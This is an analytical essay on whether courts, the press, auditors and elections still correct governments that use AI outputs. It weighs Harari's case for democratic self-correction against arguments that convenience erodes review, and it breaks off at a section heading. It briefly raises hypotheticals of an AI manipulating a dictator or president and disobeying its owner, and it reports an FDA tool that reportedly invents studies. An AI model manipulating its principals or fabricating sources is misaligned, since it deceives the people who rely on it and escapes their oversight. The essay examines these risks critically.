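# Whether the press, courts and elections still correct governments that rely on AI outputs

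## What self-correction means and where model outputs enter government

Self-correction is an institution's capacity to detect its own or another institution's mistake, assign responsibility for it and repair it. In a democracy, several groups share this work: officials who check each other's decisions, parliaments, the press, courts, auditors and, every few years, voters. The historian Yuval Noah Harari uses the term for what makes democracies safer than autocracies, but political thinkers had the idea long before him. Democratic governments can self-correct without making fewer mistakes than others, as long as somebody finds and fixes the mistakes.

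Officials now use model outputs in some of their decisions. A model output is anything a computer system produces that an official uses in a decision, such as a score, a match between two databases, a calculated debt, a summary or a draft letter. Pournaras, Majumdar and colleagues write in *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that AI increasingly informs what courts, bureaucracies and electoral systems decide, but they give no figures.

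Correction has five stages:

1. The error leaves a record.
2. Someone detects it.
3. Someone has to answer for it.
4. An authority orders a change.
5. Someone repairs the harm.

This order is typical but not strict. An agency may pay compensation without settling who was responsible for the error, and a new government may scrap a faulty system for reasons unrelated to the fault. But an early failure usually blocks the later steps. For example, a judge cannot overturn a decision that nobody has recognised as wrong.

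An internal reviewer, an official who checks a colleague's decision, has the case file and can catch an error before it does much harm. Without one, the error goes undetected until the person harmed complains. Journalists can compare a hundred people's letters and find the same mistake in all of them, which no single complainant can do. Without the press, people may still detect single errors but miss patterns. Auditors examine files that nobody has complained about and find out whether the agency kept proper files at all. Without auditors, a record can be missing for years before someone needs it and notices.

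Parliament makes a minister answer in public. Without it, responsibility tends to stop at the junior official who signed the letter. A court can order an agency to change a decision it would rather keep, a change that would otherwise depend on the agency's goodwill. Elections are the final sanction because they let voters dismiss a government that knows about an error and won't fix it, though one vote has to cover everything the government did. Courts can order a correction and parliaments can fund it, but the agency that made the mistake usually has to carry it out, case by case.

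### Tocqueville, Popper and Deutsch

In *Democracy in America*, whose first volume came out in 1835, the French writer Alexis de Tocqueville found American laws often defective or incomplete and thought aristocracies far better at legislating. But he wrote that the great advantage of the Americans lay in "being able to commit faults which they may afterward repair".

He thought the faults would stay repairable because officials hold power only briefly and a corrupt or incapable official has no motive to combine with another. The ambition of each also helps to expose the other, so a fault is usually limited to one person and one term of office. Software badly weakens this argument. If every office in a benefits agency runs the same program, every office makes the same mistake, and nobody has a neighbouring office's correct result to compare it with. The mistake can also outlast the official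 who ordered the program.

Tocqueville added the condition that the country must be able to survive its bad laws while it waits for better ones. He warned that many nations may perish while they await the consequences of their errors (quoted on Quotewise). *Repairable Mistakes*, Knowledge Problem's commentary on the same part of the book, adds that mistakes stay repairable only while the means of repairing them remain intact.

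In *From the archives*, an article for The Economist, the philosopher Karl Popper (1988) asked how to set up a state so that people can get rid of bad rulers without bloodshed. He wanted this question to replace the one thinkers had asked since Plato, which was who should rule. His answer was a majority vote that removes the government. He defended it on the grounds that nobody has yet invented a better procedure, and did not claim that majorities judge well.

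This does little to help a person whom an agency has wrongly refused a benefit, for reasons Popper himself gave. Civil servants run the benefits office, and he remarked in passing that they are difficult, perhaps impossible, to hold accountable. A majority may also be content with an error that affects a minority. In a passage of *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945) that Club Troppo's *Rules for revolution and the use of force* (2010) reproduces, Popper imagined everyone under six feet tall voting that everyone over six feet should pay all the taxes. He concluded that a democracy has to limit its rulers' powers as well as elect them. He also disliked coalitions, because he thought voters could judge only a government that was clearly responsible for what it did. Responsibility is also less clear when a minister can blame a software supplier.

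Karl Deutsch's *The Nerves of Government* (1963) explains self-correction by treating the state as a feedback loop. Deutsch, a political scientist, had befriended Norbert Wiener at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where Wiener was developing cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. Wiener came to the Deutsch home every Sunday, according to Taylor and Russett (2020) in *Karl W. Deutsch*. Seibel (2012) describes the loop's parts in *Berechnendes Regieren*. Receptors take in information about the world, which is filtered before it reaches a decision centre. Officials there compare it with memories of past events and issue instructions. The results of those instructions return through the receptors, so the government can see whether it got what it wanted.

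Deutsch's central claim was that a system cannot survive in the long run if it blocks or misdirects its own learning. Too much concentrated power can block learning by making a government less sensitive to its surroundings. He liked to say that the Soviet Union was "all mouth and no ear". He thought the history of revolutions could be written as a history of governments that had too little news from inside their own countries.

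The loop explains detection well but explains little of what happens next. Seibel observes that the cybernetic planners who followed Deutsch faced a society with no agreement about the target. Margaret Levi makes a harsher objection in the Niskanen Center's *When politics dams feedback*. She argues that the authorities in the Colorado River Basin ignored Mexico, the weaker state governments and small farmers because of power and politics, and that better information alone would have changed little. An agency can know that it is wrong and carry on, so detection should be kept separate from responsibility and from the order to change. *Momentum and control*, a conceptual paper in the cybernetic tradition, attributes more of the problem to timing. It argues that democracies run on nineteenth-century concepts, and that lags and distortions easily overwhelm the feedback they need.

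### Three kinds of model output

For correction, the cleverness of the software matters less than what it leaves behind for someone who wants to check it later.

A fixed-rule calculation applies a formula that a programmer wrote. For example, an invented benefit might pay £600 a month, minus half of whatever the claimant earns above £500. Someone who earns £920 would receive 600 − 0.5 × (920 − 500) = £390. The same inputs always give the same answer. If the agency keeps the inputs, the result and the version of the rule it used, a reviewer can redo the sum by hand and identify the line that is wrong. But agencies update their software, and if an agency keeps only the current version, nobody may be able to reproduce a decision from three years ago.

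A risk score estimates how likely a person is to do something, such as commit fraud or reoffend, usually from data on past cases. About one in five people with an accurate fraud score of 0.8 are honest, so finding that one such claimant is honest does not show that her score was wrong. To check the scores, a reviewer needs outcomes for hundreds of people, including low scorers, and an agency that investigates only high scorers never collects outcomes for the rest. A useful record therefore includes the score, the data behind it, the version of the model and the results of some checks on people picked at random. It also includes the threshold at which officials act, which is a human choice that a reviewer can question separately. The agency would investigate a claimant who scored 0.8 if the threshold were 0.7, but not if it were 0.9.

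Language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, can condense a sixty-page case file into one page or draft a letter refusing a claim. Peterson (2026), in *AI Governance under Political Turnover*, points out that these models are probabilistic and can fail in opaque ways. Rule-bound administrations can therefore use them only where someone can check the outputs against law and procedure and record the checks.

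A full record of a summary or draft includes the source documents, the instruction, the model version, the output and any changes the official made before signing. If the official saves only the signed text, a later reader cannot tell which sentences a person thought about, or even whether a model was involved. Running the model again may produce a different text. Omissions are even harder to detect, because nothing in a summary shows that a fact is missing. To find one, a reviewer has to read the sixty pages, which is the work the agency bought the software to avoid. Peterson also cites early evidence that staff often adopt these tools on their own initiative, under uneven rules, which suggests that their record-keeping may not be careful.

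A clerk who misreads a payslip leaves no record of her reasoning either. Peterson grants that a well-built layer of checks around AI can make departures from the law easier to detect. The kinds of output also overlap in practice, since a language model can write the code for a procedure, and that code then becomes a fixed rule.

### One claim, from application to appeal

Joan Pike, an invented school cleaner, applies for the £600 benefit described above. In March her employer reports her pay as £900, then files a corrected figure of £920. The agency's program adds the two figures together when it should replace the first with the second. It therefore records her earnings as £1,820, the formula gives a result below zero, and her payment falls from £390 to nothing.

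This fixed-rule error left a clear record, because the payroll data contains both entries. Joan could spot it at once if her statement listed them separately. If the statement shows only a total, she knows something is wrong but can't tell what.

Her earnings also appear to have doubled within a month. This pushes her fraud score over the threshold, and the agency opens an investigation. Joan may never learn that she has a score. The investigator could notice the double entry if he opens the payroll data rather than starting from the total.

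Joan phones to explain, and a clerk types a note of the call. A language model summarises Joan's file for the caseworker. The summary gives her March earnings as £1,820 and leaves out the call. The caseworker could open the note, but she has forty files to get through and the summary reads well, so she relies on it and refuses Joan's payment for March. Researchers call it automation bias when people follow a system's advice despite available evidence that it is wrong. The model drafts a letter that gives the reason as earnings above the limit, and the caseworker signs it.

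Joan asks the agency to reconsider. A second official works from the same summary and agrees with the first, so the claim now looks unusually well examined in the record. This is a shared error, a mistake that passes several checks because all of them rely on the same model output.

At the appeal tribunal, somebody compares the agency's figure with a document from outside the agency for the first time. Joan's bank statement shows a single payment of £920. The judge overturns the decision and orders the agency to pay her the £390. This corrects the mistake in Joan's case, although nobody has been held accountable for it.

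The program still adds corrected figures to old ones. Peterson uses an old distinction between "fire alarm" oversight, which relies on third parties to complain, and "police patrol" oversight, in which overseers look for problems themselves. Joan's appeal was a fire alarm, but it dealt only with her case. An auditor who recalculated a random sample of March decisions would be doing police patrol oversight, and would probably find the fault. A journalist with twenty letters like Joan's might find it too, or a member of parliament whose constituents keep bringing them in, if the agency releases the data. If none of them finds it, voters won't hear of it before the next election.

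Suppose the fault affects 2,000 claimants a month, all of whom have a corrected pay figure. A clerk who made the same mistake by hand would affect only the cases she handled. If an audit finds the fault after three months, the agency has 6,000 decisions to reopen. If a newspaper finds it after two years, the agency has 48,000, and by then some claimants have gone into debt or lost their homes, which a late payment of £390 does not undo.

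Governments make mistakes without AI too, and a clerk could also have lost Joan's payslip. Mistakes in model outputs are therefore weak evidence that self-correction is failing. Self-correction depends on whether people still find these mistakes and fix them for everyone affected, and on how long that takes compared with mistakes officials make without a model. Slower correction can outweigh a gain in accuracy. In a steady state, the number of people living with an uncorrected mistake equals the number of new mistakes each month multiplied by the number of months each one lasts. A program that makes half as many mistakes as the clerks it replaced, but whose mistakes take four times as long to correct, doubles that number.

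## Harari's case that self-correction makes democracies safer

Harari's *Nexus* (2024) is a history of information networks from the Stone Age to AI. He describes a dictatorship as a network in which all information flows to one centre, which issues all orders. In a democracy, a lot of information also reaches the centre, but companies, associations and private people exchange information among themselves and make many decisions without asking the government. He thinks this difference matters more than the difference in ideals, because it determines what happens after a mistake.

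He makes his case about AI in pieces, across the book and several interviews. Put together, it has four premises:

1. AI makes mistakes, even when it can process more information than any human could.
2. A centralised government that relies on AI has no mechanism to correct those mistakes.
3. A distributed government has many people and institutions that can correct them.
4. An autocrat is a single person, so an AI that learned to manipulate him could control the whole state.

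If all four hold, AI is less dangerous in a democracy than in an autocracy.

### How far the premises hold

It is hard to dispute that AI makes mistakes. In *AI Will Take Over Human Systems From Within*, an interview with Noema magazine, Harari calls AI "very, very fallible" and says the same of humans.

Harari supports the second premise with the example of the Soviet Union. A few people in Moscow could not process a whole country's information fast enough, so they made bad economic decisions, and nobody could correct them. In the United States, voters and firms could replace whoever had made the wrong choice. Some people now argue that AI solves the Soviet planners' problem, since it improves with amounts of data that would overwhelm a person. Harari treats this as a serious hypothesis, but he answers that a faster central authority still has nobody to find its errors, and that this "Leninist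 AI" will sooner or later make a terrible mistake.

For the third premise, Harari gives the example of an AI that has learned to manipulate the US president. In Spotmedia's *AI is not all good news for dictators*, he says it might still face opposition from Congress, the Supreme Court, state governors, the media, large corporations and campaign groups. Barcelona City Council's review of *Nexus* also lists universities among the institutions that, in his account, keep each other in check.

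Having several institutions check a government helps only if they reach their judgements separately. Suppose a court, a newspaper and a parliamentary committee each miss half of an agency's errors. If they work from separate evidence and their misses are independent, one error in eight (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125) gets past all three. If they all read the same model-written summary and it leads them to miss the same errors, half the errors get past all three, and the second and third checks add nothing. The two caseworkers in Joan Pike's case shared an error in the same way.

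Philosophy Now's review, *Nexus by Yuval Noah Harari*, similarly argues that if AI displaces all other sources of information, its errors will stay uncorrected because it "doesn't know what it doesn't know". Harari told Noema that even in capitalist societies, single companies are monopolising one field after another and AI is producing extremely centralised information networks. A country can therefore keep its elections and courts while the information voters and judges rely on becomes as centralised as in a dictatorship.

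The fourth premise rests on the history of palace politics. Harari says that no democratic revolution ever toppled a Roman emperor, but subordinates assassinated, overthrew or manipulated dozens of them. In *Nexus* he imagines a security algorithm warning a dictator that his defence minister is about to kill him. If the dictator has the minister shot, the algorithm has decided who runs the army. If he ignores the warning and it was true, he dies. Harari's conversation with the physicist Max Tegmark at Davos in January 2026 also contrasted democracies, which correct themselves, with autocracies, which may have a single point of failure.

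Harari's argument seems right, although an elected president also takes some decisions alone, such as ordering an air strike, and could do a lot of damage before anybody intervened. But the argument is about somebody (or something) seizing power, so it has little bearing on a benefits office, where a false figure can go through without any manipulation.

A newer argument is that autocracies may damage their AI by training it to lie. In *Yuval Noah Harari on Donald Trump's Core Delusion*, a New York Times conversation, Klein and Harari (2026) discuss a Russian government that wants its AI to tell people that Russia is a democracy. It would have to train the model to lie about this and be truthful about everything else. Harari thinks a rich regime could manage that for a few topics, but would end up with a very bad AI if it tried it with many. Ezra Klein, the interviewer, says there is good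 evidence that such training degrades a model, but neither names a study. If they are right, autocracies will have less accurate AI as well as fewer people to correct it. The loss of accuracy would probably be small for a payments system, since a regime has no ideological reason to falsify a cleaner's earnings.

### What Harari changed after 2018

Six years before *Nexus*, Harari expected AI to help dictators. *Why Technology Favors Tyranny* (Harari, 2018), an essay for The Atlantic, described democracy and dictatorship as two data-processing systems and used the Soviet example, as *Nexus* later did, but reached nearly the opposite conclusion. Machine learning works better with more data, so a government that put a billion people's records into one database would get better algorithms than one that respected privacy and held partial records on a million. Harari thought the concentration of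 information, which had been the main handicap of authoritarian regimes in the twentieth century, might become their decisive advantage.

In 2018 Harari wrote that we should fear AI because it would probably always obey its human masters. He now calls it an agent that makes its own decisions, and warns Vladimir Putin and Nicolás Maduro against rushing to embrace it. While an obedient AI strengthens whoever owns it, one that might disobey threatens a ruler who has put it at the centre of his government.

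Error also matters much more in the later version. The essay compared the two systems mainly by how much information each could handle, while *Nexus* compares them by how they respond to their own mistakes. The essay did describe an error by Facebook's translation software, though. In October 2017 a Palestinian labourer posted a picture of himself beside a bulldozer on Facebook, with the words "Good morning". The software translated the greeting as "Hurt them", and Israeli security forces arrested him. They released him once they realised that the algorithm was wrong.

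Harari told the story as a warning about surveillance, but it is also a case of correction. Somebody detected the error after the man's arrest and ordered his release, though his post still came down. As a Palestinian in the West Bank, he could not vote in Israeli elections, so the correction did not depend on his power as a voter.

Harari still fears digital dictatorship. *Will AI shape our political future*, a Deccan Herald review of *Nexus*, describes his view of AI's effect on totalitarian regimes as mixed. AI makes total surveillance easier, but a surveillance system that powerful could act against the autocrat it serves. His present claim is therefore compatible with AI making autocracies both more oppressive and more fragile.

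### The conditions he sets

Harari thinks elections are not enough and that a democracy needs what he calls the entire range of self-correcting mechanisms, including independent courts and a free press. In Russia and Venezuela, he told Noema, the public gave power to somebody who then would not give it back. Once a government controls the courts and the media, it can easily manipulate election results, and it may keep holding elections as a ritual that it wins with 90 per cent of the vote.

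Harari thinks finding the truth is expensive while fiction is cheap, so more information does not by itself produce more knowledge. Institutions that correct governments need money to pay people to check that information. A government that censors nothing could formally meet his condition but fail it in practice because no newspaper can afford a reporter to read the benefits agency's files.

Harari also thinks correction depends on how political opponents see each other. In a working democracy, the losing side lets the winners try their policies and is prepared to admit after a few years if they worked. If each side sees the other as an enemy tribe, it treats every election as a war, has no reason to accept the result, and sees admitting a mistake as surrender.

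In his conversation with Klein, Harari connects self-correction to the willingness to admit error. The United States Constitution, which opens with "We the people", includes a procedure for amendment because its drafters knew they might be wrong, while the Ten Commandments are presented as God's word and have no such procedure. By the same reasoning, an agency that presents its software as infallible would have no reason to build an appeals process.

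The most important condition for model outputs is that people understand them well enough to object. According to SuperSummary's guide to *Nexus*, algorithms must remain understandable and transparent to citizens and courts. One example in the book is Eric Loomis, a Wisconsin man whose sentencing judge had seen a risk score for him. The company that sold the software kept its method secret, so neither Loomis nor the judge could find out how it had calculated the score.

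Disclosure would solve only part of this problem. Harari observes that people tend to explain their decisions with one or two reasons, while an algorithm may give a little weight to each of a thousand facts. If a bank refused a customer a loan and listed all thousand facts, she might still have no idea what to dispute. He proposes that regulators employ experts who, with help from AI, examine algorithms and report their findings in terms ordinary people can follow. The regulator would then face a similar problem, since it would be using model outputs to check model outputs.

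People can easily check a fixed rule like the one behind Joan's benefit. A risk score that combines a thousand facts is harder to challenge, and a language model's summary is perhaps the hardest.

Harari's recent interviews suggest that he expects people to lose this ability. According to Business Today's *Sapiens author warns*, he fears a "collective dementia" in which people no longer understand the financial, legal and administrative systems that govern their lives. He calls AIs "bureaucratic natives", in contrast to humans, who evolved in forests and find offices unnatural. Hindustan Times' *Yuval Noah Harari on the economic and political perils of AI*, which carries The Economist's account of another interview, reports that he expects the change in about ten years, when people would understand the financial system about as well as chickens do now. He supports these predictions mostly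 with analogies.

If Harari's predictions about AI come true, they undermine his comparison between democracies and dictatorships, because democracies would keep their institutions but lose much of the benefit. He asked Klein what it would mean for democracy, "or also for dictatorship", when neither the American president nor the Chinese one understands finance any more. A free press cannot expose errors that no journalist can recognise, and judges cannot rule on them.

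Klein objected that societies already depend on systems nobody fully understands, such as markets, and that markets correct errors rather well. Harari replied that until now humans had always been a limit on such systems, because somebody had to understand something to make a decision, and that AI removes this limit. Klein also argued that modern life has become too complicated for the institutions meant to correct it, and that AI might help them keep up. Harari agreed that AI would probably solve many mysteries of nature, but thought it would also create new systems too complicated for people to understand or control.

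Harari's reply answers the objection about markets better than the objection that AI could help people check governments. An auditor could use AI today to search 50,000 benefit decisions for double-counted earnings, which doesn't require a financial system too complex for people to understand. Whether auditors get such tools and check the results is a more practical question than the one Harari was answering.

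### Safer than an autocracy, or safe enough

Harari's premises support the comparative claim that democracies correct errors in model outputs better than autocracies do. This is easily confused with the absolute claim that democracies correct them soon enough, and for enough of the people affected, that citizens can reasonably put up with the errors that remain. Evidence about how badly dictatorships do cannot establish the absolute claim.

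Suppose the benefits agencies in two countries, an autocracy and a democracy, each make 1,000 wrong decisions a month. The autocracy takes 60 months to correct an error and the democracy takes 12. In a steady state, 60,000 people in the autocracy and 12,000 in the democracy are living with an uncorrected error. Both agencies then buy software that makes errors harder to find, and the democracy's delay triples to 36 months while the autocracy's stays the same. The democracy is still safer than the autocracy, but it now has 36,000 people living with an uncorrected error, three times as many as before.

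Harari's claim that democracies correct their errors better than autocracies would hold both before and after a democracy bought the software. For the people affected, a better comparison is with their own country before the purchase, or with the standard its laws promise them. Australia, the Netherlands and Britain were all democracies when they took years to correct Robodebt, the childcare benefits affair and Horizon, respectively. Those delays count against Harari's claim only if an autocracy would have been quicker.

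Readers of *Nexus* move from the comparative claim, that democracies are safer than autocracies, to the absolute claim that democracies are safe. Duncan's New York Times review, *Pulling Back the Silicon Curtain*, praises parts of the book as wise and bold, and credits it with reminding us that democratic societies can still prevent AI's most dangerous excesses. That is close to the absolute claim, which could be true, but the weakness of autocracies is not evidence for it.

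### Famine and the free press

The best-known evidence that democracies are safer than other governments comes from famines and predates modern AI. The economist Amartya Sen argues in *Development as Freedom* (1999) that no famine has ever occurred in a functioning democracy. A government that faces elections and press criticism has a strong reason to act when food runs short, and newspapers help it find out where. India's last famine under British rule killed millions in Bengal in 1943, and Sen finds none after independence in 1947.

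By Harari's account, close to 30 million people died in China's famine of 1958 to 1961, while the government kept its disastrous policies for three years. Local officials competed to report good harvests, and at the height of the famine the authorities believed they had 100 million tonnes more grain than they did. Premise 2 applies here even without computers, because no opposition party or newspaper could tell the central government that its figures were wrong.

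People starved under elected governments in Malawi in 2002 and Niger in 2005, so the claim that democracies don't have famines depends heavily on how many deaths count as a famine. Democracies also tend to be richer, and wealth protects people from hunger too. India is a useful case partly because it was a poor democracy, which helps separate the effect of democracy from that of wealth.

In *The Political Economy of Government Responsiveness* (2002), Timothy Besley and Robin Burgess used data on 16 Indian states from 1958 to 1992. They tested whether governments in states where more people bought newspapers handed out more food when harvests fell and spent more on relief when floods damaged crops. In a state with median newspaper circulation, a 10 per cent fall in food production went with a 1 per cent rise in public food distribution. In a state at the 75th percentile, the rise was about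 2.3 per cent. Newspapers in regional languages, rather than English or Hindi, accounted for the effect. Regional papers are more likely to report on a local flood, and their readers are more likely to vote in the affected state.

States with many newspaper readers also differ in other ways, which Besley and Burgess tried to account for by controlling for factors such as income and by using newspaper ownership to predict circulation. Even if they succeeded, they compared states within one democracy, so their result supports the idea that a press makes elected governments respond but isn't direct evidence about autocracies. It also means that two democracies with the same constitution can correct errors at very different rates, which is a reason to doubt any single answer to whether democracies are safe enough.

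Sen himself recognized that the absence of famine proves little. In *Hunger and Public Action* (1989), he and Jean Drèze found that India's ordinary death rate was much higher than China's. They estimated that this excess killed more people in India every eight years than the famine had killed in China. Famine makes headlines, and an opposition party can easily blame the government for it. Chronic undernourishment kills people a few at a time, in places reporters rarely visit, and India's press and voters tolerated it for decades.

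Errors in model outputs are usually hard to see, more like chronic hunger than famine. Joan's loss of £390 isn't newsworthy, her neighbours may think she did something wrong, and the other 1,999 people affected that month live in different towns and don't know about each other. So the strongest evidence for democratic self-correction comes from the kind of error that is easiest to see.

### How autocracies correct themselves

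Harari overstates the second premise when he says that a centralised system has no mechanism for correction. Jidong Chen, Jennifer Pan and Yiqing Xu tested this in China in *Sources of Authoritarian Responsiveness* (2016). They sent requests for help with a welfare benefit to the websites of 2,103 county governments and varied the wording at random. About a third of the counties answered the basic request. Noticeably more replied when the writer threatened collective action or a complaint to a higher level of government. Claiming to be a loyal member of the Communist Party made no difference.

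Two thirds of the counties ignored the basic request, and those that replied did not necessarily correct a decision. But threatening to complain to an official's superiors worked without any election or independent court. The centre wants to know when its subordinates are failing, so it lets citizens inform on them. This is the "fire alarm" oversight from the discussion of Joan's appeal, with the party leadership as the overseer.

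China also tests policies before adopting them everywhere. Sebastian Heilmann's *From Local Experiments to National Policy* (2008) describes how local officials try something out and the central government spreads what seems to work. This can keep a bad program from spreading beyond one city, which a democracy may fail to do if it launches its software nationwide on a single day.

Shaoda Wang and David Yang's *Policy Experimentation in China* (2021) examined 633 of the trials and found that more than 80 per cent took place in areas richer than average. Local politicians who hoped for promotion also put in extra money and effort that the rest of the country could not match. The central government did not fully allow for either problem when it judged the results, so it overestimated how well the policies worked. Harari would recognise the weakness, because central officials were relying on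 reports from people whose careers depended on good news, as they had in 1958, though with far less terrible results.

A narrower but still substantial version of the second premise survives. An autocracy can correct its junior officials when its leaders want to know about their mistakes. It has much more trouble correcting mistakes that the leaders made themselves or would rather not hear about, since nobody can force the leaders to listen. On this reading, the democratic advantage is greatest for large political errors. It may be quite small for a routine fault in a benefits program, which no ruler has reason to protect and which a democratic minister may have reasons to deny.

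### Runciman on past recoveries

Defenders of democracy often answer such doubts by pointing to its record. According to SuperSummary's guide, Harari takes hope from episodes like the New Deal, when American democracy adapted to the Great Depression, and expects the same flexibility to matter in responding to AI.

The political theorist David Runciman thinks that this record makes people complacent. In *The Confidence Trap* (2013) he goes through seven crises, from 1918 to the financial crash of 2008, in which established democracies looked close to failure and then recovered. Each time people learned that democracy survives its mistakes, so they had less reason to prevent the next one and put off repairs. Runciman draws heavily on Tocqueville, but he worries that people will let a fault grow if they count on repairing it later.

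We can't infer how often democracies fail from seven crises that a historian chose, and the democracies that survived will always look resilient. Runciman doesn't predict collapse either. But his argument weakens the inference from past recoveries to future ones, because recoveries change how people behave. Harari too uses the 2008 crash, in his conversation with Klein, as an example of what happens when almost nobody understands a system. A few mathematicians and bankers had invented collateralised debt obligations, securities built from bundles of other people's debts. The politicians who were supposed to regulate these securities did not understand them, and for several years everyone seemed to be getting richer. The United States had elections, independent courts and a free press throughout, but it corrected the error only after the crash.

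## The case that convenience erodes review

Harari expects people to stop checking governments when the systems become too complicated to understand. They could also stop because checking takes time and feels unnecessary when a tool is usually right. This could happen with software that is simple and fairly accurate, even if nobody wants less oversight.

The argument is that when a tool saves officials time, managers give them more cases, which leaves less time for each check. After some years, officials can no longer do the work without the tool. They also record thinner reasons for their decisions, which makes the decisions harder to challenge. *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) describes a similar decline, though its estimates of how many years this takes come from a simulation.

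Each link is plausible, but each could also be false, and evidence for one is not evidence for the next.

### From saved time to harder challenges

The argument that convenience erodes review first assumes that the tool saves time even after officials have checked and corrected its output. Two law professors at Boston University, Hartzog and Silbey (2025), doubt that it always does. Their *How AI Destroys Institutions*, the fullest statement of the case against AI in public institutions, argues that people spend so much effort finding and repairing a model's false statements that they become less productive. If that were generally true, the assumption would be wrong, although a manager might still raise the caseload because a supplier had promised savings. The test is whether the total time per case, including corrections and reopened cases, falls.

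An agency that saves time by using AI could have staff examine refusals for longer instead of giving them more cases. Hartzog and Silbey expect institutions to replace people for financial reasons as soon as AI looks good enough. US federal agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI in their 2025 inventory, 445 of them "high-impact" (Caputo 2026, *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*). The government was cutting its expert workforce in the same period, which fits that prediction, but the cuts followed presidential orders to shrink the government and might well have happened without any software. If the number of cases per official stays level for some years after an agency buys an AI tool, the claim that saved time leads to higher caseloads is wrong. Higher caseloads also benefit claimants by shortening their wait.

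A caseworker can take on more cases without shortening her checks if a language model saves her enough time on other work. Suppose she handles 14 cases in a seven-hour day, or 30 minutes each. She spends 20 minutes reading the file and writing the letter, and 10 minutes checking the result. A language model cuts the first part to 5 minutes. If her caseload doubles to 28, she has 15 minutes per case and can still spend 10 of them checking. Her checks have to get shorter only if managers raise her caseload above 28. At 42 cases, she has 5 minutes for each check.

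But reading the file was a check. Joan Pike's caseworker would have found the note of her phone call if she had read the whole file, even if she wasn't looking for mistakes. At 28 cases a day, the timesheet would show no loss, although the caseworker had given up the 15 minutes when she was most likely to notice something odd. A better test is to plant known errors in the files and see whether officials who use the tool catch as many as they did before. Researchers have run roughly this kind of experiment.

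Hartzog and Silbey point out that employees pass on skills when one takes over another's job and adapts what her predecessor did. A caseworker who learned by reading sixty-page files may recognise a double payroll entry at once, while a successor who has read only summaries may not know such entries exist. Their evidence includes a 2025 survey by Hao-Ping Lee and colleagues, in which office workers reported putting less mental effort into tasks when they used generative AI. Putting less effort into a task doesn't show that they lost the ability to do it, and Hartzog and Silbey call this research young. An agency could test whether the tool erodes skill by taking it away for a day every few months and comparing its staff with people who never had it.

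Skills can also fade without any rise in caseload. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes firms that stop investing in human abilities because they expect to automate the task soon. An agency that expects new software next year has the same reason not to train examiners this year, and it will have too few of them if the software works poorly.

The length of a refusal letter is a poor measure of whether the reasons on file have become thinner, because a language model writes a page as easily as a line. A better test is to give the file to an official who hasn't seen the decision and ask her to reach the result from the recorded facts and rule. If she can do this as often as before, the reasons haven't become thinner, and this step in the argument is false. In Hartzog and Silbey's example, a health insurer's AI filter rejects a bill, and the patient probably learns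 that her costs have gone up but not whether there was a good reason. Caputo expects the opposite in welfare offices, where a model could write a personal explanation for everyone whose claim the agency refuses. A fluent explanation can still be false, as Joan's was.

The number of appeals can't show whether challenging a decision has become harder, because appeals fall both when decisions improve and when people give up. Suppose auditors find 100 wrong refusals in a sample, 30 of which the claimants had challenged. After the agency installs AI software, a sample of the same size contains 60 wrong refusals, 18 of which were challenged. Appeals against wrong refusals have fallen by 40 per cent, but claimants still challenge 30 per cent of them, so challenging a decision is no harder than it was. If they had challenged only 6 of the 60, the share would have fallen to 10 per cent, and review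 would have weakened even though the agency was making fewer mistakes.

The last link can feed back into the second. A manager who sees few successful appeals may conclude that the tool works well and raise the caseload again.

### Hartzog and Silbey on the design of AI

Hartzog and Silbey blame the way companies design AI systems. They use the term "affordance" for a use that an object's properties encourage, such as drinking from a mug. They argue that current AI encourages people to hand over skilled work, which erodes expertise, and to automate choices, which removes chances to reflect or object. They say it also isolates colleagues from each other. By "institution" they mean the shared norms of a field such as law or medicine, rather than a particular court or hospital.

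Proponents of this argument think the harm comes from AI that people use exactly as its makers intended. When an output is wrong, somebody has to correct it or the error spreads. When it is right, staff get less practice and their managers value them less, so the institution loses in both cases. This makes the argument hard to refute, because both better and worse software could count as evidence for it.

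Their point that AI can remove opportunities to object matters most for correction. They imagine a tax authority that tells someone she owes $100,000 and, when she disputes it, replies that its new AI system found the debt and nobody knows exactly how. She has no step in the reasoning to dispute. They also recall Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who decided not to alert his superiors when an early-warning system wrongly reported American missiles. Software has nothing at stake and no reason to defy an order. No written procedure lists the judgement of people like Petrov as a check, so an agency that automates their jobs may not realise it has lost one. However, Petrov was reviewing a machine's output, so his case also shows that a person can do this correctly under enormous pressure.

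Another of the paper's examples supports its theory less well. The US Food and Drug Administration uses an AI system called Elsa in its approval process, and Elsa reportedly invents studies. Employees noticed and complained, and the complaint reached the press. This is good evidence that the tool is unreliable, but it also shows staff detecting errors, which should happen less and less if the theory is right.

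Hartzog and Silbey call AI systems "a death sentence for civic institutions". Their evidence is largely sociological theory, reported incidents and early research on skills. It supports the much weaker claim that these tools can damage review and that agencies have incentives to let this happen. Hartzog and Silbey concede that institutions were fragile and ineffective before AI, and that removing AI would not necessarily fix them.

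### Kulveit and colleagues on states that need people less

Governments have two reasons to treat their citizens well, according to Kulveit and colleagues. Citizens vote, and the state cannot function without people to pay taxes, staff its offices and serve in its army and police. Rulers who needed educated workers and willing soldiers had reasons to build schools and extend political rights. Officials and soldiers could also refuse an order they found intolerable.

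AI could weaken the second reason without affecting the first. If a state drew most of its revenue from the profits of AI companies and ran its offices and security forces with few people, it could hold elections on schedule and still have less to fear from ignoring the public. Services might improve, and crime and petty corruption might fall, so citizens might not notice the change for a long time.

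Kulveit and colleagues compare this with rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue rather than on taxing their people. Such governments can buy the loyalty of elites and the military, and have less need to bargain with everyone else. The comparison has limits. Norway was already a settled democracy when it found oil in 1969 and remained one, so institutions can outlast the dependence on taxpayers that helped create them. No state yet lives mainly on taxes from AI. And Joan pays little tax today, but the state still provides a tribunal that can overrule its own agency for her, so law and habit evidently protect some people whose taxes it doesn't need.

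Kulveit and colleagues blame the loss of human participation, whereas Hartzog and Silbey blame design. The difference matters most as AI improves. A system that explained every output clearly would answer part of Hartzog and Silbey's complaint, but it would worsen the problem Kulveit and colleagues describe, because better systems make people easier to replace. Kulveit and colleagues say explicitly that aligning each AI system with its designers' intentions would not be enough.

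The two arguments also imply failures at different stages of correction. If Hartzog and Silbey are right, agencies will keep poorer records, officials will detect fewer errors and nobody will know who is responsible. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, a minister may know that the program double-counts earnings but have little to lose by leaving the error in place.

### Why a few shared errors matter so much

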